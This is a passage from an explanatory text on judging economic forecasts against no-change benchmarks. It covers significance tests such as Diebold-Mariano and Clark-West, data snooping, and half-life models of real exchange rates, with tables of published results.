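The figures are a best case, because they assume that the forecaster knows the long-run average and the half-life exactly. They also show why the historical mean is a strong alternative to the no-change forecast for some inflation rates but a weak one for exchange rates and oil prices, which return to their averages slowly, if at all. Unlike a daily price, a single month's inflation rate contains a lot of noise, so averaging several months can improve the forecast, and many inflation studies use the average of the last 12 months as their benchmark.

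### Rival benchmarks for commodity prices

Kwas and Rubaszek (2021), in *Forecasting Commodity Prices*, asked whether the random walk is the right benchmark for commodities. They tested alternatives on WTI, Brent, natural gas, copper, gold, silver, wheat and maize, and evaluated the forecasts from January 2000 to March 2021.

For nominal prices, their alternative was the futures price, the price traders agree today for later delivery. It requires no estimation. They used end-of-month prices throughout, which avoids the monthly-average problem, and used the price of the contract closest to expiry as the spot price. At 12 months the futures price had a U of 0.94 for WTI, 0.96 for Brent, 0.91 for natural gas, 0.87 for gold and 0.98 for silver, but 1.07 for copper. Only the result for gold was statistically significant. They had no reliable 12-month futures for wheat or maize and did not test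 24 months for any commodity.

For real prices, they tested a forecast in which the price gradually returns to its average over all data from 1980 (1982 for WTI) to the forecast origin. They estimated the speed of return in two ways. An autoregression estimates the share of the gap between the price and its average that remains after one month, then compounds that share over the horizon. A local projection runs a separate regression for each horizon of h months, of the price change over the next h months on the current price. The table gives Theil's U for both.

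| Real price | Autoregression, 12 months | Autoregression, 24 months | Local projection, 12 months | Local projection, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTI | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| Brent | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Natural gas | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Copper | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Gold | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Silver | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Wheat | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
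| Maize | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The gains are largest for wheat and copper, and at 24 months they are significant at the 5 percent level with both methods. The two methods disagree for oil, probably because of estimation error. Twenty years of data contain only ten separate two-year periods for estimating a local projection, whereas an autoregression uses about 240 monthly changes.

Kwas and Rubaszek measured real prices as monthly averages and carried forward the latest average, so their no-change forecast is the weaker one. If daily prices are close to a random walk, the correction eliminates the autoregression's gain for WTI at 12 months, but at 24 months it only raises U from 0.962 to 0.969. The gains for wheat and copper barely shrink.

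They recommend futures prices as an additional benchmark for nominal commodity prices, and a local projection as an additional or even alternative benchmark for real prices. Adding a benchmark is safer than replacing one, because results against different benchmarks can't be compared without conversion. If a model of the real Brent price has a U of 0.93 at 24 months and the autoregression has a U of 0.948 on the same dates, the model's RMSE is 0.98 times the autoregression's. Most of the model's advantage over the no-change forecast then comes from predicting a slow return to the average, which a one-variable regression can also do.

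## Testing whether a win is more than chance

A Theil's U of 0.95 at 24 months means that the model's typical error was 5 percent smaller than that of the no-change forecast on the dates in the sample. A forecaster needs to know whether the model would also win on other dates. Thirty years of monthly forecasts provide 360 forecast origins, but they contain far less information than 360 independent results.

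### Overlapping forecasts

The errors of 24-month forecasts made in January and February 2000 share 23 of 24 monthly changes. If the series is a random walk, the errors of no-change forecasts made k months apart have a correlation of 1 − k/24. The correlation is 0.96 for forecasts made one month apart and 0.5 for those made a year apart, and it reaches zero only at 24 months.

Let V be the variance of a single error at a horizon of h months. For large N, the average of N monthly errors then has variance:

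Var(average) = (V/N) × [1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/h)] = (V/N) × h, with k running from 1 to h − 1

The bracket equals h, so at 24 months the average of 360 errors is only as precise as the average of 15 independent ones. This is also the number of separate 24-month windows in 30 years, compared with 30 separate windows at 12 months. Squared errors are a little less correlated, with a correlation of (1 − k/h)² if the steps are normally distributed, but at 24 months the average of 360 of them is still only as precise as the average of about 22 independent ones.

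This makes a U of 0.95 easy to reach by luck. Let c be the typical size of a model's predicted changes relative to the actual changes, and r the correlation between the two, measured around zero. Then:

U² = 1 − 2cr + c²

Suppose c is 0.3, the predictions change slowly over time, and the model is useless, so the true r is zero. Its U should then be about 1.04. But in a sample with 15 separate windows, r varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√15, or 0.26. An r of 0.31 is enough for a U of 0.95, and a useless model would do at least that well about one time in nine. With 360 independent results, the standard error would be 0.05, and a useless model would almost never do that well. A useless model would reach a U of about 0.91 or lower at 24 months, or 0.95 or lower at 12 months, only one time in twenty.

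### The Diebold-Mariano test

The usual test comes from Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, which appeared in a journal in 1995. For each forecast origin t, the researcher computes a loss difference:

d(t) = (error of the no-change forecast)² − (error of the model)²

A positive value means that the model won on that date. The test statistic is the average loss difference divided by its standard error:

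DM = average of d / √{ [γ(0) + 2γ(1) + … + 2γ(h−1)] / N }

Here γ(k) is the covariance between loss differences k months apart. The sum stops at h − 1 because the errors of the best possible h-month-ahead forecasts are uncorrelated when the forecasts are made h or more months apart. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of forecasts have the same expected squared error. In large samples, a statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96 rejects it at the 5 percent level. The errors need not be normally distributed or average zero, and the two forecasts' errors may be correlated.

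*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) compares the DM statistic to the Sharpe ratio, which is a fund's average return divided by the variability of its returns. If two models have the same U, the one whose good and bad results come in long runs gets the lower DM statistic.

In small samples the formula underestimates the standard error, so the test finds too many winners. The standard remedy, from David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold in 1997, is to compare the statistic with Student's t-distribution and multiply it by:

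√{ [N + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/N] / N }

| Monthly forecasts (N) | Multiplier, 12 months | Multiplier, 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 240 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 120 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 24 | 0.52 | 0 |

With 24 origins and a horizon of 24 months, the corrected statistic is always zero, whatever the forecasts were.

The correction is now routine. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), for example, uses it to compare machine-learning forecasts of inflation with a Phillips curve (a model that predicts inflation from unemployment) on 204 to 208 observations. It estimates the standard error with a method in the style of Whitney Newey and Kenneth West, which gives less weight to covariances at longer lags. When forecasts overlap, this weighting makes the standard error too small and a win look more significant than it is. If the loss differences were correlated like the random-walk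 errors above, the weights would reduce the bracket at 24 months from 24 to 16, making the standard error 18 percent too small and the statistic 22 percent too large. With 360 forecasts, the small-sample correction would lower the statistic by only 7 percent.

Without the weights, the estimated variance can be negative, which makes the statistic impossible to compute. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts six steps ahead and got a negative variance in about 20 percent of samples with 16 forecasts and in over 40 percent of those with 8. Sixteen forecasts at six steps is the same ratio of forecasts to horizon as 64 monthly forecasts at 24 months. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative variance as zero, which automatically makes the difference significant. Harvey and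 colleagues got the most reliable results from a test proposed by Laura Coroneo and Fabrizio Iacone, which uses a variance estimate that can't be negative.

Even a good variance estimate fails if the loss differences are very persistent. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, showed that they often are when the rival is a naive benchmark, because a naive forecast can be wrong in the same direction for years. They simulated 100 forecasts from two methods. When one method was truly better, the test, with one common choice of settings, detected the difference in 99.5 percent of samples if the predictor behind the forecasts had no persistence, but in 34 percent if the predictor kept 75 percent of its value from one period to the next. When the methods were equally accurate and the predictor kept 95 percent of its value, the test declared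 a significant difference in 45 percent of samples instead of the intended 5 percent.

They also tested an autoregression's forecasts of euro-area inflation from 2010 to 2020, using 44 quarterly outcomes and horizons of up to eight quarters. Four quarters ahead, its RMSE was 0.81 times that of a ten-year rolling average and 0.71 times that of a constant forecast of 2 percent (both are square roots of ratios of average squared errors). Eight quarters ahead, the ratios were 1.05 and 0.96. The test failed to reject equal accuracy even at short horizons, where the benchmarks were clearly worse. An insignificant result at one or two years is therefore weak evidence that a model has no advantage.

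### Nested models and the Clark-West test

Many forecasting models contain the no-change forecast as a special case. For example, a regression that predicts the change in an exchange rate from the gap between two countries' interest rates predicts no change if all its coefficients are zero. Econometricians say such a model nests the no-change forecast.

Even if the true coefficients are zero, estimates from a limited sample will differ from zero, so the larger model will predict changes unrelated to the outcome. These predictions add noise to its errors and push U above 1. For example, a useless estimated drift term gives a U of 1.05 at 24 months. A U slightly above 1, the usual result in exchange-rate research since Meese and Rogoff, can therefore come from a useless model or from one with a little real information.

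Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, proposed a test that removes the expected effect of this noise. They subtract the squared gap between the two forecasts from the larger model's squared error before comparing it with the smaller model's:

f(t) = (error of the no-change forecast)² − [(error of the model)² − (model's forecast − no-change forecast)²]

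The test statistic is the average of f divided by its standard error, which must allow for overlap in the same way as the Diebold-Mariano test. The test is one-sided, so a value above 1.645 rejects the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level. When the benchmark is the no-change forecast, the formula simplifies to:

f(t) = 2 × (actual change) × (predicted change)

The test therefore measures whether predicted and actual changes tend to go in the same direction, with large changes counting for more. In the earlier example of a real effective exchange rate, the index stood at 100, the model forecast 105 and the outcome was 102. The loss difference in the Diebold-Mariano test is 4 − 9 = −5, which counts against the model. In the Clark-West test, f is 2 × 2 × 5 = 20, which counts in the model's favour.

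The two tests have different null hypotheses:

- In the Diebold-Mariano test, the model's forecasts, including their estimation errors, are exactly as accurate on average as the no-change forecast.
- In the Clark-West test, the model's extra predictors have true coefficients of zero and so contain no information about the future change.

A model can therefore pass the Clark-West test with a U above 1. It passes if r in the formula for U² is reliably above zero, but U is below 1 only if r is greater than c/2. Suppose that r is 0.2 and the predicted changes are half as large as the actual ones, so c is 0.5. U is then 1.02, which means the model did worse than a no-change forecast. Halving every predicted change would lower U to 0.98, so the predictor is useful, but the model overreacts to it.

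Clark and West compared an autoregression for US GDP growth with a larger model that added an index of economic activity from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Each model used the latest 67 quarters to forecast one quarter ahead, 80 times from 1985 to 2004. The larger model's mean squared error was slightly higher, at 3.93 against 3.89, an RMSE ratio of 1.005. Yet the Clark-West statistic was 2.07, strong evidence that the index contained useful information. There was no such evidence for monthly stock returns, where a model based on dividends had an RMSE 1.02 times that of a constant forecast and a statistic of 0.04.

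The ordinary test is far too cautious for nested models. In 48 sets of simulations where the extra predictors were useless, a Diebold-Mariano-type test at the 10 percent level found a significant gain in a median of 0.8 percent of samples, compared with 8 percent for the Clark-West test. In one simulation with a useful predictor, which lowered the squared error by about 5 percent (a U of about 0.97), the ordinary test detected the gain 3 percent of the time and the Clark-West test 19 percent. These were one-step forecasts. For longer horizons and small samples, Clark and West found that a bootstrap was distinctly more reliable. A bootstrap generates thousands of artificial samples in which the null hypothesis is true to estimate how large the statistic can get by chance.

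### Searching over many models

A test at the 5 percent level is meant for a single comparison. A researcher who tries 20 useless and unrelated models has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" winner. Econometricians call this data snooping. The table shows the typical U of the best of several useless models, with 30 years of monthly forecast origins and the same assumptions as before (predicted changes are 0.3 times the size of actual ones, and predictions move slowly).

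| Useless models tried | Best U, 12 months | Best U, 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

At 24 months, if five useless models are tested independently, the chance that at least one reaches a U of 0.95 or lower is about 45 percent. Real models resemble one another, so testing 20 of them amounts to fewer than 20 independent attempts. But researchers also choose the predictors, the start of the sample, the length of the estimation window and how to remove trends from the data, and trying different options adds attempts. Rossi's 2013 survey of exchange-rate forecasting found that data transformations such as detrending can substantially change the results.

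Halbert White's "reality check", published in 2000, accounts for the researcher having tried many models. Its null hypothesis is that even the best of them is no more accurate than the benchmark. The researcher computes each model's average loss difference from the benchmark and takes the largest. A bootstrap then draws blocks of consecutive dates at random from the sample, which preserves the correlation between neighbouring months and between models. For each draw, the researcher recomputes the averages, subtracts each model's original average and takes the largest result. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the best result tends to be when no model has an advantage. In 2005 Peter Hansen proposed a variant that is less sensitive to very poor models, which can hide a good one in White's version.

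The check works only if the researcher includes every model they tried, and it can't account for models other people tried on the same data. Researchers all work with the same thirty years of oil prices, so anyone who has read the literature already knows which predictors worked.

Retesting one model whenever new data arrive is also a form of search, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, use a method that allows continuous monitoring, but they test whether forecast probabilities match outcomes, not whether a model beats a benchmark. Because forecasts made 12 months ahead overlap, they split them into 12 series, each with one forecast a year. Under one rule they describe, rejecting at the 5 percent level then requires a measure of evidence of about 135, compared with 20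 for forecasts one month ahead.

Selective publication has the same effect as data snooping, even if each researcher tests a single model. If 40 teams each test one useless model at the 5 percent level, about two will find a significant gain. If only those two publish, every published result is a win. Nobody can measure the effect directly, because unpublished tests leave no record. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi 2021) quotes a similar complaint by Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch about the literature on stock returns. They wrote that studies use different methods and periods and contradict one another, but "most readers are left with the impression that 'prediction works'". When Goyal and Welch re-tested the published models in 2008, most forecast worse than the historical average return. The best protection is to test a model on data from after its publication, since no one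 could have searched those data beforehand.

### Wins confined to one period

A single episode, such as the price collapse in the earlier example, can pull a model's U well below 1 even if the model loses to the no-change forecast on most dates. A full-sample U can also hide longer runs of wins and losses.

Rossi concluded in a 2013 survey that exchange-rate models beat the random walk only for some countries and for short periods. Byrne and colleagues note that some of the most encouraging results, from models based on central banks' interest-rate rules, can change when researchers choose different forecast dates. In her 2021 article, Rossi recommends measuring accuracy over parts of the sample. She warns against testing for changes in a model's coefficients instead, because either the coefficients or the model's relative accuracy can change without the other changing.

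Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, developed two tests that allow the relative accuracy of forecasts to change over time. Their fluctuation test computes the average loss difference over a fixed window, such as ten years, and moves the window through the sample one month at a time. Its null hypothesis is that the two forecasts are equally accurate at every date. To reject it, the largest test statistic must exceed a cut-off higher than the usual 1.96, because the test examines many windows. Their one-time reversal test looks for a single date at which the relative accuracy changed. They used both tests to compare exchange-rate models based on money supplies and incomes with a random walk. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, proposed replacing both with standard tests for a change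 in the average loss difference.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), who developed a scan test for winning periods of any length, point out in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* that rejecting equal accuracy doesn't identify which forecast is better. At long horizons, the forecast periods also overlap. A ten-year window contains only five separate 24-month periods, so even a large local gain may be a single lucky episode. A significant fluctuation test is useful for future forecasts only if the forecaster can tell in advance when the model will work.

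### Scoring a single path

Some studies, especially of neural networks, hold back only the last 12 or 24 months of the data. They forecast one month ahead, two months ahead and so on from a single origin, then compute one RMSE over the whole path. That RMSE may include 24 errors, but they all depend on what happened after one date.

Suppose a model predicts that the oil price will fall steadily by 20 percent over 24 months, and it falls steadily by 30 percent. Each of the model's errors is one third of the no-change forecast's, so U is 0.33. If the price had risen steadily by 30 percent instead, the same forecasts would have had errors five thirds as large as the no-change forecast's, and U would have been 1.67. The 24 errors can't show whether the model predicted the right direction through skill or by chance.

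A useless model often beats the no-change forecast by luck. If a series follows a random walk and the model predicts a steady trend that reaches 0.3 times the typical 24-month change, it wins on about 45 percent of paths. If the trend is as large as the typical change, it still wins on about 32 percent. A researcher who tries three or four such models on the same path will probably find one that wins.

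A Diebold-Mariano test on the 24 errors of one path doesn't help show whether a win is more than chance. The test assumes that the loss differences have the same average and variance throughout, but errors grow with the horizon, and errors along a path are strongly correlated. In a random walk, the no-change errors at 12 and 24 months from the same origin have a correlation of 0.71. Estimating how much the result would vary between origins requires more than one origin. Hundreds of monthly origins include periods when the price rose, fell and stayed flat, so a model that always predicts a fall will be wrong in many of them, even though the origins provide only as much information as 15 or 30 independent results.

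Using many series instead of many origins is a weaker solution, because series often move together. If the dollar rises sharply in the last two years of the data, a model that predicted a stronger dollar will beat the no-change forecast for the euro, the pound and the yen. A study that scores 30 currencies over only those two years has 30 values of U, but they are not independent because they all come from the same 24 months.

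## Exchange rates: the random walk and the return to a long-run average

Exchange rates have the longest record of comparison with a no-change forecast. *Empirical exchange rate models of the seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) forecast the dollar's rate against the pound, the mark and the yen, and its trade-weighted average, at horizons from one to 12 months. A random walk did as well as any of the estimated models.

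Meese and Rogoff tested three economic models that treat a currency as an asset whose price depends on conditions in two countries' money markets. In Jacob Frenkel and John Bilson's model, goods prices adjust at once, so faster money growth at home weakens the currency immediately. In Rudiger Dornbusch and Jeffrey Frankel's model, goods prices adjust slowly, so a rise in interest rates can strengthen the currency for a while. Peter Hooper and John Morton added the current account to Dornbusch and Frankel's model.

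Meese and Rogoff gave the models a large advantage by supplying the actual later values of money supplies, incomes and interest rates, which a real forecaster would have to forecast. The models still did no better than the random walk, so poor forecasts of the predictors can't explain the failure. Either the models were wrong or their coefficients were estimated too imprecisely, since major currencies had floated for less than a decade. Meese and Rogoff took up this question in a companion chapter, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983). In *Was It Real?* (Meese and Rogoff, 1985), they turned to real exchange rates and interest rates, with a new test that allowed for overlapping forecasts. They concluded that economic models explained real exchange rates no better than nominal ones.

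A model can be right about what moves a currency and still forecast no better than a random walk. Byrne and colleagues cite an argument for this by Charles Engel and Kenneth West. They assume that today's exchange rate already reflects everything traders expect about future money supplies and interest rates, and that traders care about distant years almost as much as about the next one. If money supplies and interest rates also wander without returning to an average, the exchange rate moves almost entirely in response to news, which nobody can forecast.

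### Monetary, interest-parity and Taylor-rule models since 1983

Most later studies use only predictors that a forecaster knows at the forecast origin. They regress the change in the exchange rate over the next h months on one such predictor, z:

s(t+h) − s(t) = β0 + β1 × z(t) + error

Here s is the logarithm of the price of a dollar in the home currency. The choice of z depends on the theory:

- Purchasing power parity (PPP) holds that exchange rates eventually offset differences in price levels. The predictor is the gap between the two countries' relative price level and the exchange rate.
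- In the monetary model, z is the gap between the exchange rate and the level implied by the two countries' money supplies and outputs.
- Uncovered interest parity holds that a currency with high interest rates should lose enough value to offset the extra interest. The predictor is the difference in interest rates. In practice such currencies have often gained value, so researchers let the data determine the sign of β1.
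- A Taylor rule, named after the economist John Taylor, describes how a central bank raises its interest rate when inflation is above target or output is above its sustainable level. The predictor is the interest-rate difference implied by the two countries' rules.

The table gives the median Theil's U, relative to a random walk without drift, that Byrne and colleagues found for dollar exchange rates four and eight quarters ahead. They estimated a single β1 for all currencies. The numbers in parentheses show how many currencies had a U below 1, out of 17 in the first period and 10 in the others.

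| Model | 1995–98, 12 months | 1995–98, 24 months | 1999–2013, 12 months | 1999–2013, 24 months | 2007–13, 12 months | 2007–13, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPP | 0.87 (15) | 0.72 (15) | 0.99 (8) | 0.97 (7) | 0.93 (8) | 0.95 (6) |
| Monetary | 0.79 (15) | 0.55 (15) | 1.10 (1) | 1.30 (1) | 1.02 (3) | 1.06 (4) |
| Interest parity | 0.97 (11) | 0.86 (11) | 1.04 (2) | 1.07 (2) | 1.02 (4) | 0.99 (5) |
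| Taylor rule | 1.04 (5) | 1.08 (4) | 1.03 (1) | 1.07 (2) | 1.00 (4) | 0.98 (8) |

The monetary model did very well for 1995 to 1998, with a median U of 0.55, but the median rose to 1.30 in the following period. Its 15 early wins were far from independent, because the forecasts covered only two separate 24-month spans and eight of the 17 currencies were about to merge into the euro. Only PPP had a median below 1 in every period and at both horizons.

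The Taylor rule does poorly in this table, but other researchers have reported better results. Ince, Molodtsova and Papell list papers in which Taylor-rule models beat the random walk, and Rossi concluded in a 2013 survey that these models do better than several alternatives. Byrne and colleagues say the gains in that literature come mainly at short horizons. When they let the coefficients drift over time, the Taylor rule's median U at 24 months fell to 0.85 in 1995–98, but it was 1.08 in 1999–2013.

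*Exchange rate prediction redux* (Cheung, Chinn and colleagues, 2017) tested a wider set of models, adding ones based on the yield curve and on measures of risk and liquidity. It covered forecasts one, four and 20 quarters ahead, so it has results for 12 months but not for 24. No model consistently beat the random walk in squared error, although PPP did fairly well.

### A fixed speed of return

If PPP holds in the long run, a REER should return to some average level. A country whose goods become much dearer than its rivals' tends to lose customers, and either its currency or its relative prices eventually fall. The half-life model turns this idea into a forecast:

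forecast of y(t+h) = average + r^h × [y(t) − average]

Here y is the logarithm of the REER, the average comes from the estimation window, and r is the share of today's gap that remains after one month. The forecaster doesn't estimate r. It follows from an assumed half-life of H months:

r = 0.5^(1/H)

Ca' Zorzi, Muck and Rubaszek (2015), in *Real Exchange Rate Forecasting and PPP*, assumed a half-life of five years, meaning that half of any gap between a real effective exchange rate (REER) and its long-run average closes in that time. The share of a gap that remains after one month, r, is then 0.9885. About 13 percent of the gap closes in 12 months and 24 percent in 24 months. If a REER is 10 percent above its average today, the forecast is about 8.7 percent above it in one year and 7.6 percent above it in two.

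The five-year half-life comes from Rogoff's 1996 survey of studies that mostly used more than a century of annual data. He concluded that half of a gap closes in three to five years. Ca' Zorzi and colleagues chose the slow end of that range to keep short-horizon forecasts close to no change. Other economists doubt the range, and some found that the data for a single country contain almost no information about the half-life. But the studies in the survey used data from before the 1990s, and the forecasts begin in 1990, so the test period had little influence on the choice of r.

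### The most that the model can gain

Suppose the half-life model is exactly true. Let g be today's gap from the average and V the variance of such gaps over the long run. The gap h months later is r^h × g plus an unpredictable part. The variance of the later gap is also V, and the predictable part accounts for r^(2h) × V of it, which leaves the forecast with a mean squared error of:

Half-life model: (1 − r^(2h))V

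The no-change forecast makes the same unpredictable error. It also misses the expected return toward the average, (1 − r^h) × g, whose average square is (1 − r^h)² × V. Its mean squared error is therefore:

No change: (1 − r^(2h))V + (1 − r^h)²V = 2(1 − r^h)V

Because 1 − r^(2h) equals (1 − r^h)(1 + r^h), the squared-error ratio simplifies to:

Squared-error ratio = (1 + r^h) / 2

Its square root is the U given earlier for a gradual return to the average, which is 0.97 at 12 months and 0.94 at 24 months with a five-year half-life. No forecast based only on the REER's past can do better on average, because the model is assumed to be true.

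The half-life model is most useful for currencies that are far from their averages. It gives the same forecast as the no-change model when the REER is at its average. When the gap between the REER and its average is twice its typical size, the expected U falls to 0.88 at 12 months and 0.80 at 24.

Under the same assumptions, and if the shocks are normally distributed, the model can predict the right direction at most 58 percent of the time at 12 months and 61 percent at 24.

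Proving that the model works is also hard. In a 30-year sample of a single currency, luck alone can often produce a U of 0.94 at 24 months, as the section on statistical tests showed. So even if the half-life model is true, its improvement on the no-change forecast might not be statistically significant.

In practice, a forecaster doesn't know the long-run average either, and gaps last so long that 15 years of data give a poor estimate of it. Under the formulas in Ca' Zorzi and colleagues, the error in this estimate has a variance of about 0.56V, more than half the variance of the gaps. The model predicts that only a small fraction of the gap will close, so the error does limited damage, but it still raises the expected U to 0.99 at 12 months and 0.97 at 24.

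### Results for nine currencies

Ca' Zorzi and colleagues compared the half-life model with a no-change forecast for nine REERs published by the BIS. They used the 15-year rolling windows described in the first section and forecast from 1990 to early 2012. They also tested an autoregression of the same form, but estimated both r and the average from each window. The table gives Theil's U, the square root of the squared-error ratio they report.

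| REER | Five-year half-life, 12 months | Five-year half-life, 24 months | Estimated r, 12 months | Estimated r, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro | 0.96 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| New Zealand dollar | 0.96 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Mexican peso | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| US dollar | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| British pound | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Swiss franc | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
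| Japanese yen | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Canadian dollar | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Australian dollar | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

The half-life model beat the no-change forecast for seven of the nine currencies at both horizons. In Diebold-Mariano tests, three of the wins were significant at the 5 percent level at 12 months and six at 24 months. The seven wins are not independent, because a REER is measured against other currencies and a rise in one is partly a fall in others. The 22 years of data also contain only 11 separate 24-month periods.

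At 24 months, five currencies had a U below the theoretical limit of 0.94, which is possible because the limit is an average over many samples. These currencies may have returned to their long-run averages faster than the model assumes, or started unusually far from them.

### Why estimating r spoils the forecast

The estimated model has the same form as the half-life model and can adapt to each currency, but at 12 months it beat the no-change forecast only for the Mexican peso.

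The problem is that r is hard to estimate precisely. If the true r is 0.9885, its estimate from 180 months of data has a standard error of about 0.011. An estimate one standard error too low implies a half-life of 2.5 years, and one that is one standard error too high implies almost no return to the average. The forecast raises r to the 12th or 24th power, so a small error in r grows with the horizon. Error in the estimated average adds to the forecast error.

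Ca' Zorzi and colleagues use an approximation for the combined effect, in which R is the number of months in the window and σ² is the variance of the monthly shocks:

Extra squared error ≈ (σ²/R) × { h² × r^(2(h−1)) + [(1 − r^h)/(1 − r)]² }

With a true half-life of five years and a 15-year window, the estimated model would have a U of about 1.03 at 12 months and 1.04 at 24, so it would be less accurate than the no-change forecast even though its form is exactly right. The actual averages, 1.04 and 1.02, are close. Ca' Zorzi and colleagues calculate that the estimated model is less accurate than the no-change forecast whenever the true half-life is longer than about three years.

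The estimated model did better with longer windows. Among the eight currencies other than the Australian dollar, it beat the no-change forecast at 24 months for one currency with a 10-year window, four with a 15-year window and six with a 20-year window. The worst result was for the pound with a 10-year window, where U was 1.83 at 24 months.

By contrast, the exact length of a fixed half-life matters little as long as it isn't too short. The next table shows U averaged over the nine currencies, with the number of wins in parentheses. The figures are again square roots of the published ratios.

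| Speed of return | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life of 1 year | 1.13 (2) | 1.06 (5) |
| Half-life of 3 years | 0.99 (6) | 0.96 (7) |
| Half-life of 5 years | 0.98 (7) | 0.95 (7) |
| Half-life of 10 years | 0.99 (7) | 0.97 (7) |
| Estimated from 15 years of data | 1.04 (1) | 1.02 (4) |

Ca' Zorzi and colleagues also tried a Bayesian model that starts from a five-year half-life and adjusts it to fit the data, a form of shrinkage. This generally did worse than keeping the half-life fixed. At one month, the squared error rose steadily with the weight on the data for six of the nine currencies. The purely estimated version did best only for the Mexican peso.

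### Where the average is a poor guide

The half-life model assumes that the long-run level of a REER is constant and that a past average measures it well. These assumptions can fail, as with the Canadian dollar, for which the fixed half-life had a U of 1.07 at 12 months and 1.11 at 24 with a 10-year window, and 1.04 and 1.07 with a 20-year window. Canada and Australia export a lot of raw materials, whose prices rose strongly in the 2000s, and this may have raised the level to which their currencies return. But that can't be the whole explanation, because New Zealand also depends on commodity exports and the model's forecasts for its currency were among its best.

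Whether a model beats the random walk can also depend on the length of the window used for the average. For the US dollar at 24 months, the fixed half-life model had a U of 0.92 with a 15-year average and 1.02 with a 10-year average.

Ca' Zorzi and colleagues then applied the model to other REERs in the same database. In 17 of these, it won for 13 at 24 months, with a U of 0.87 for Germany and 0.86 for Italy. It lost badly for some of the others:

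| REER | Five-year half-life, 12 months | Five-year half-life, 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| Greece | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Taiwan | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Hong Kong | 1.10 | 1.09 |

Prices in poorer countries tend to rise relative to those abroad as incomes catch up, which may explain the losses for Portugal and Greece. A forecaster who expected such a trend would not have predicted a return to the old average. The 13 wins are also weaker evidence than they seem, because ten of the 17 countries joined the euro in 1999 or 2001 and their REERs have moved closely together since.

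The REERs are monthly averages, so the weak benchmark described in the section on no-change forecasts could also produce false gains. If daily rates followed a random walk, correcting for this would raise the average U from 0.98 to about 1.00 at 12 months and from 0.95 to 0.96 at 24. But McCarthy and Snudden found that, for actual REERs, end-of-month and monthly-average forecasts were about equally accurate at both horizons. The gain at 24 months is therefore unlikely to come from averaging, but the gain at 12 months is small enough that it could.

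### From real to nominal exchange rates

Importers, exporters and investors mostly need forecasts of nominal rates, but a real exchange rate can return to its average through changes in the nominal rate, relative prices or both. In *Exchange rate forecasting on a napkin*, Ca' Zorzi and Rubaszek (2018) examined ten currencies against the dollar from 1975 to 2017. Over two-year periods, a 1 percent change in the real rate came with a 0.99 percent change in the nominal rate and almost no change in relative prices.

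This suggests a forecast simple enough to work out on a napkin. The forecaster first measures how far the real rate is from its average over the past 15 years. Then they assume that the nominal rate alone will close the gap, with a half-life of three years:

predicted change in the nominal rate = −(1 − r^h) × gap

About a fifth of the gap between a currency's real exchange rate and its long-run average closes in one year, and 37 percent closes in two. If the pound's real rate against the dollar is 20 percent below its average, the model predicts that the pound will rise by about 7 percent against the dollar over two years.

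Ca' Zorzi and Rubaszek tested this from 1990 onward with end-of-month exchange rates, which avoids the averaging problem. The table shows their U at 24 months, already in RMSE form, because they report no 12-month results. For the last column, a regression estimates the speed of return from all the currencies together.

| Currency against the dollar | Real rate, fixed speed | Nominal rate, fixed speed | Nominal rate, estimated speed |
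|---|---|---|---|
| British pound | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Swedish krona | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Euro | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| South Korean won | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| New Zealand dollar | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Norwegian krone | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Swiss franc | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Australian dollar | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Japanese yen | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Canadian dollar | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

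At 24 months, the average U for nominal rates with the fixed speed was 0.91, close to the limit of 0.90 for a three-year half-life. But all ten rates are measured against the dollar, so a few long swings in its value could account for much of the gain. The estimated regression did almost as well at 24 months, with an average of 0.93, but at six months it was less accurate than the no-change forecast for nine of the ten currencies. The fixed speed gave a U between 0.97 and 1.01 at six months.

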